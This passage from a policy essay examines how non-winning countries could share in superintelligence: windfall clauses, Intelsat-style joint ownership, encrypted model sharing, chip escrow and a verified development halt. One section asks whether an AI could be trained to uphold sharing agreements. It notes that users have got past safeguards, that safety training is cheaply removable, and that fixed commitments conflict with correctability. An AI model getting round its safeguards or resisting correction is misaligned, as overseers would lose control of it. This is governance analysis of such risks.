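| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

For example, a company that made $5 trillion in 2060, when world output was $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would come to about $49 each.

Signing the clause costs a company less while a windfall looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that if a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of making windfall profits by 2060, the promise would cost it about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the chance were 10%, the cost would be $6.5 billion, and shareholders would be much more likely to object. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Companies in the model compete for a smaller prize, which should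 give them less reason to skimp on safety.

A court in the company's own country would have to enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, such as a company keeping its reported profits low by spending more on data centres. The company's government could also take it over or tax away the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but the clause needs only companies' consent and could send money abroad, which governments are often reluctant to do with tax revenue.

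A company might also change its promise before any windfall arrived. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps in a 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over the terms, but people in other countries had no representative, although the nonprofit's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

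### Treaties and guarantees of access

Governments have tried to agree on sharing before anyone knew how much there would be to share. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". The Law of the Sea treaty of 1982 required seabed mining companies to share revenue and sell their technology to developing countries. The US, whose companies were among the leaders in seabed mining, refused to sign. Governments dropped the compulsory technology sales in 1994 to win over the US and other rich countries, but the Senate never ratified the treaty. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

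A treaty on sharing superintelligence could fail in the same way, since the country most likely to win has the least reason to sign. If it did sign, other members could enforce the treaty only by withholding things it still needed.

Guarantees of access are more modest and might be easier to get. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recommend them, note that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the June order cut them off. A better contract with Anthropic would not have kept the service running, because the company had to obey its government. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, which could promise, for example, six months' notice before withdrawing a model, or an exception for hospitals and cyber defenders.

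Trade agreements usually let governments suspend their obligations for national security, and Washington would surely want the same exception for AI. A guarantee of access would still be useful while the US needs foreign customers and suppliers, because even a few months' notice would give a hospital time to switch to another model. A decisive winner that no longer needed those customers and suppliers could cancel the guarantee.

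### Joint ownership

A non-winner that owns part of the winning project and can vote on its decisions is in a stronger position than a customer relying on the winner's promise. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues for sharing some power over the most capable AI as well as its benefits.

The best precedent may be Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes its history. The US had the technology and money to build the system alone, but it wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War and needed ground stations on their territory. So in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

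The US began with about 60% of the votes, and the rules ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the US share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. So that the Europeans couldn't block a decision forever, the extra requirement for some decisions fell to 8.5% after 60 days, which was exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia had between them. The US also promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, expecting worse terms. It kept that promise, and from 1973 the new agreement capped its votes at 40%, and an American company lost the right to manage the system.

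Intelsat is an encouraging example of a leader giving up control on schedule. But the US gave up control only of telephone and television links, which it could not have used to defeat the other members, and its military had separate satellites. It also still wanted allies against the Soviet Union. After the Cold War, the US had less reason to subsidise service to poor countries, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat.

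Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The US would hold 52% of the shares and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders, so the US could block them but not make them alone.

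Countries outside the project would qualify for benefits by agreeing not to train frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access to its AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All countries that followed the rules would also divide 10% of the shares, half of it equally and half by population. Kenya would get roughly 0.06% of all shares. If the project paid out $10 trillion a year, that would be about $6 billion, or a little over $100 a person. Countries would have little real choice about joining, because those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

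Forethought concedes that such a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world, but thinks a larger group might not be feasible. Most non-winners would have some income but very little say.

### Sharing the chips and the model

Because a host government could seize the project's data centres, Forethought wants half of them outside the US, with emergency off switches that all the founders' leaders could use. The project would also encrypt the trained model, give each founder part of it, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could unlock it.

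The US would still have half the data centres on its territory, and probably many of the engineers who built the model. If they could train another one within a few months, locking up the first would only delay a takeover. That might give other countries enough time to respond, but not if the stolen computers were already running a superintelligence.

Patell and Guest suggest that the US could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the US broke its promise. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips could stay there indefinitely and still be used.

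A US willing to attack a rival might also be willing to recapture its chips from the host. It would have to do both at once, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the first attack. That is harder, though perhaps not for a superintelligence. The US would also worry that the host might threaten to destroy the chips in an unrelated dispute. Patell and Guest don't expect Washington to accept an arrangement like this unless the danger of war becomes much greater.

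Another possibility is to build limits into the chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so it might arrive too late.

### Could the AI keep the promise?

A winner's promise to share might be hardest to break if its own AI refused to help break it. Developers already write documents describing how their models should behave, and Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty. Under their proposal, an AI would refuse a president's order to disable another country's power grid. Developers could also train the AI to carry out a sharing agreement, for instance by sending every new vaccine formula to the World Health Organization.

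To rely on this, other countries would need several difficult things to be true:

- The training works. Users have repeatedly found ways to make models do things their developers tried to prevent.
- It stays in place. Anyone with access to a trained model can cheaply remove some kinds of safety training.
- There is no second AI. A secret model in another data centre might not have the same scruples.
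- The AI passes the commitment on. If it helps to build its successor, the successor must honour the agreement too.

An AI could also help a winner without breaking any rule. It might discover a new material that engineers later use in weapons. An AI that refused all research with possible military uses would be less threatening, but it would also refuse a lot of useful scientific work.

Making an AI's commitments permanent also conflicts with safety. If developers can correct the AI's goals, their government can probably order them to remove the commitments, but if nobody can change the goals, any mistake in them may be permanent. One compromise would be to let developers change the AI only with the consent of several governments, but those governments would again need some way to stop the winner from acting alone.

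Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that AI systems that are better at keeping promises would also be better at making threats. A country that could guarantee its AI would deliver medicines could also guarantee punishment for anyone who disobeyed.

### What can non-winners bargain with?

Several countries have things the US needs before it wins. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Germany. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory used with them. Forethought's history of Intelsat notes that the US depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. Europeans initially thought of threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but realised they didn't have the technology.

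The US also has leverage over these suppliers. ASML's machines use light sources developed in California, and the US has used export controls to restrict where ASML can sell. South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American military protection. And a boycott would work far more slowly than America's June order did. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have.

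Other forms of leverage have limits too:

- Talent: American AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Their governments could forbid them to work there, but a democracy would find that hard to justify, and some researchers would take American citizenship instead.
- Data-centre sites: a host country can cut off the power. The US could respond by keeping its most important models at home.
- Markets: AI companies need foreign revenue to pay for new data centres, so the threat of losing Europe would hurt now. It would hurt much less once the winner's own economy was growing rapidly.

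All of this leverage is likely to shrink as AI advances, so non-winners should use it early. They should also ask for things that would be hard to take back, such as data centres on their own territory, shares in the project or a copy of the model. A promise of future payments would be worth much less.

Countries would bargain better together, because the US could punish the Netherlands alone much more easily than the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea at once. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies first agree among themselves and then approach Washington. They could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets or build a joint AI project modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. In return, the US would get their money, researchers and a secure supply of chips.

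Each member of the group would be tempted to make its own deal. Washington could offer Japan better access to models in exchange for leaving the group, and the others would then have less to bargain with. Forethought admits that many of its proposed threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed superintelligence was close. They probably would, but the US would also be more willing to make its own threats.

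Poor countries would depend on this group's generosity. The Netherlands could use its machines to win a share for Kenya, but Dutch voters might prefer a larger share for themselves.

### Agreeing not to build it

Non-winners would not have to trust a winner if nobody built superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said developers should wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that if the US stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". An agreed halt would avoid this problem if both countries kept to it.

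Aschenbrenner's objection, again, is that breaking out of such an agreement would be too easy and too rewarding.

How easily a country could secretly break a halt depends on how much computing power it could hide. Suppose that reaching superintelligence would take a million advanced chips six months. A secret site with 50,000 chips would need ten years, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years during the halt, the same site would then need only 13 months. A lasting agreement would therefore have to restrict research on better algorithms or gradually lower the number of chips a country could use without inspection.

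Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from ordinary AI, the conditions under which inspections have worked. This seems too optimistic now that companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to develop new models. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. Inspectors inside could find out more, though they might also learn how to build better AI and take that knowledge home.

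Past treaties suggest how much inspections matter. The Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it in 1972. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and confirmed the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles. Inspectors could count data centres as easily as missile bases, but they could miss a new algorithm, which is at least as easy to hide as a laboratory. Middle powers could help with inspections, since they make much of the equipment needed for advanced chips and could track where those chips go.

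Detection may not need to be perfect. If a secret project needed 13 months and inspectors would probably find it within six, other countries would have time to restart their own work or sabotage it, but they probably would not if it needed only three months. The best time to begin a halt is therefore while superintelligence still seems to require a great deal of computing power.

A halt would make non-winners wait longer for any cures that only superintelligence could find. It would also have to end eventually, or at least many governments would want it to. But in the meantime, no country would have won, and middle powers would still have chip-making machines, researchers and markets to bargain with.
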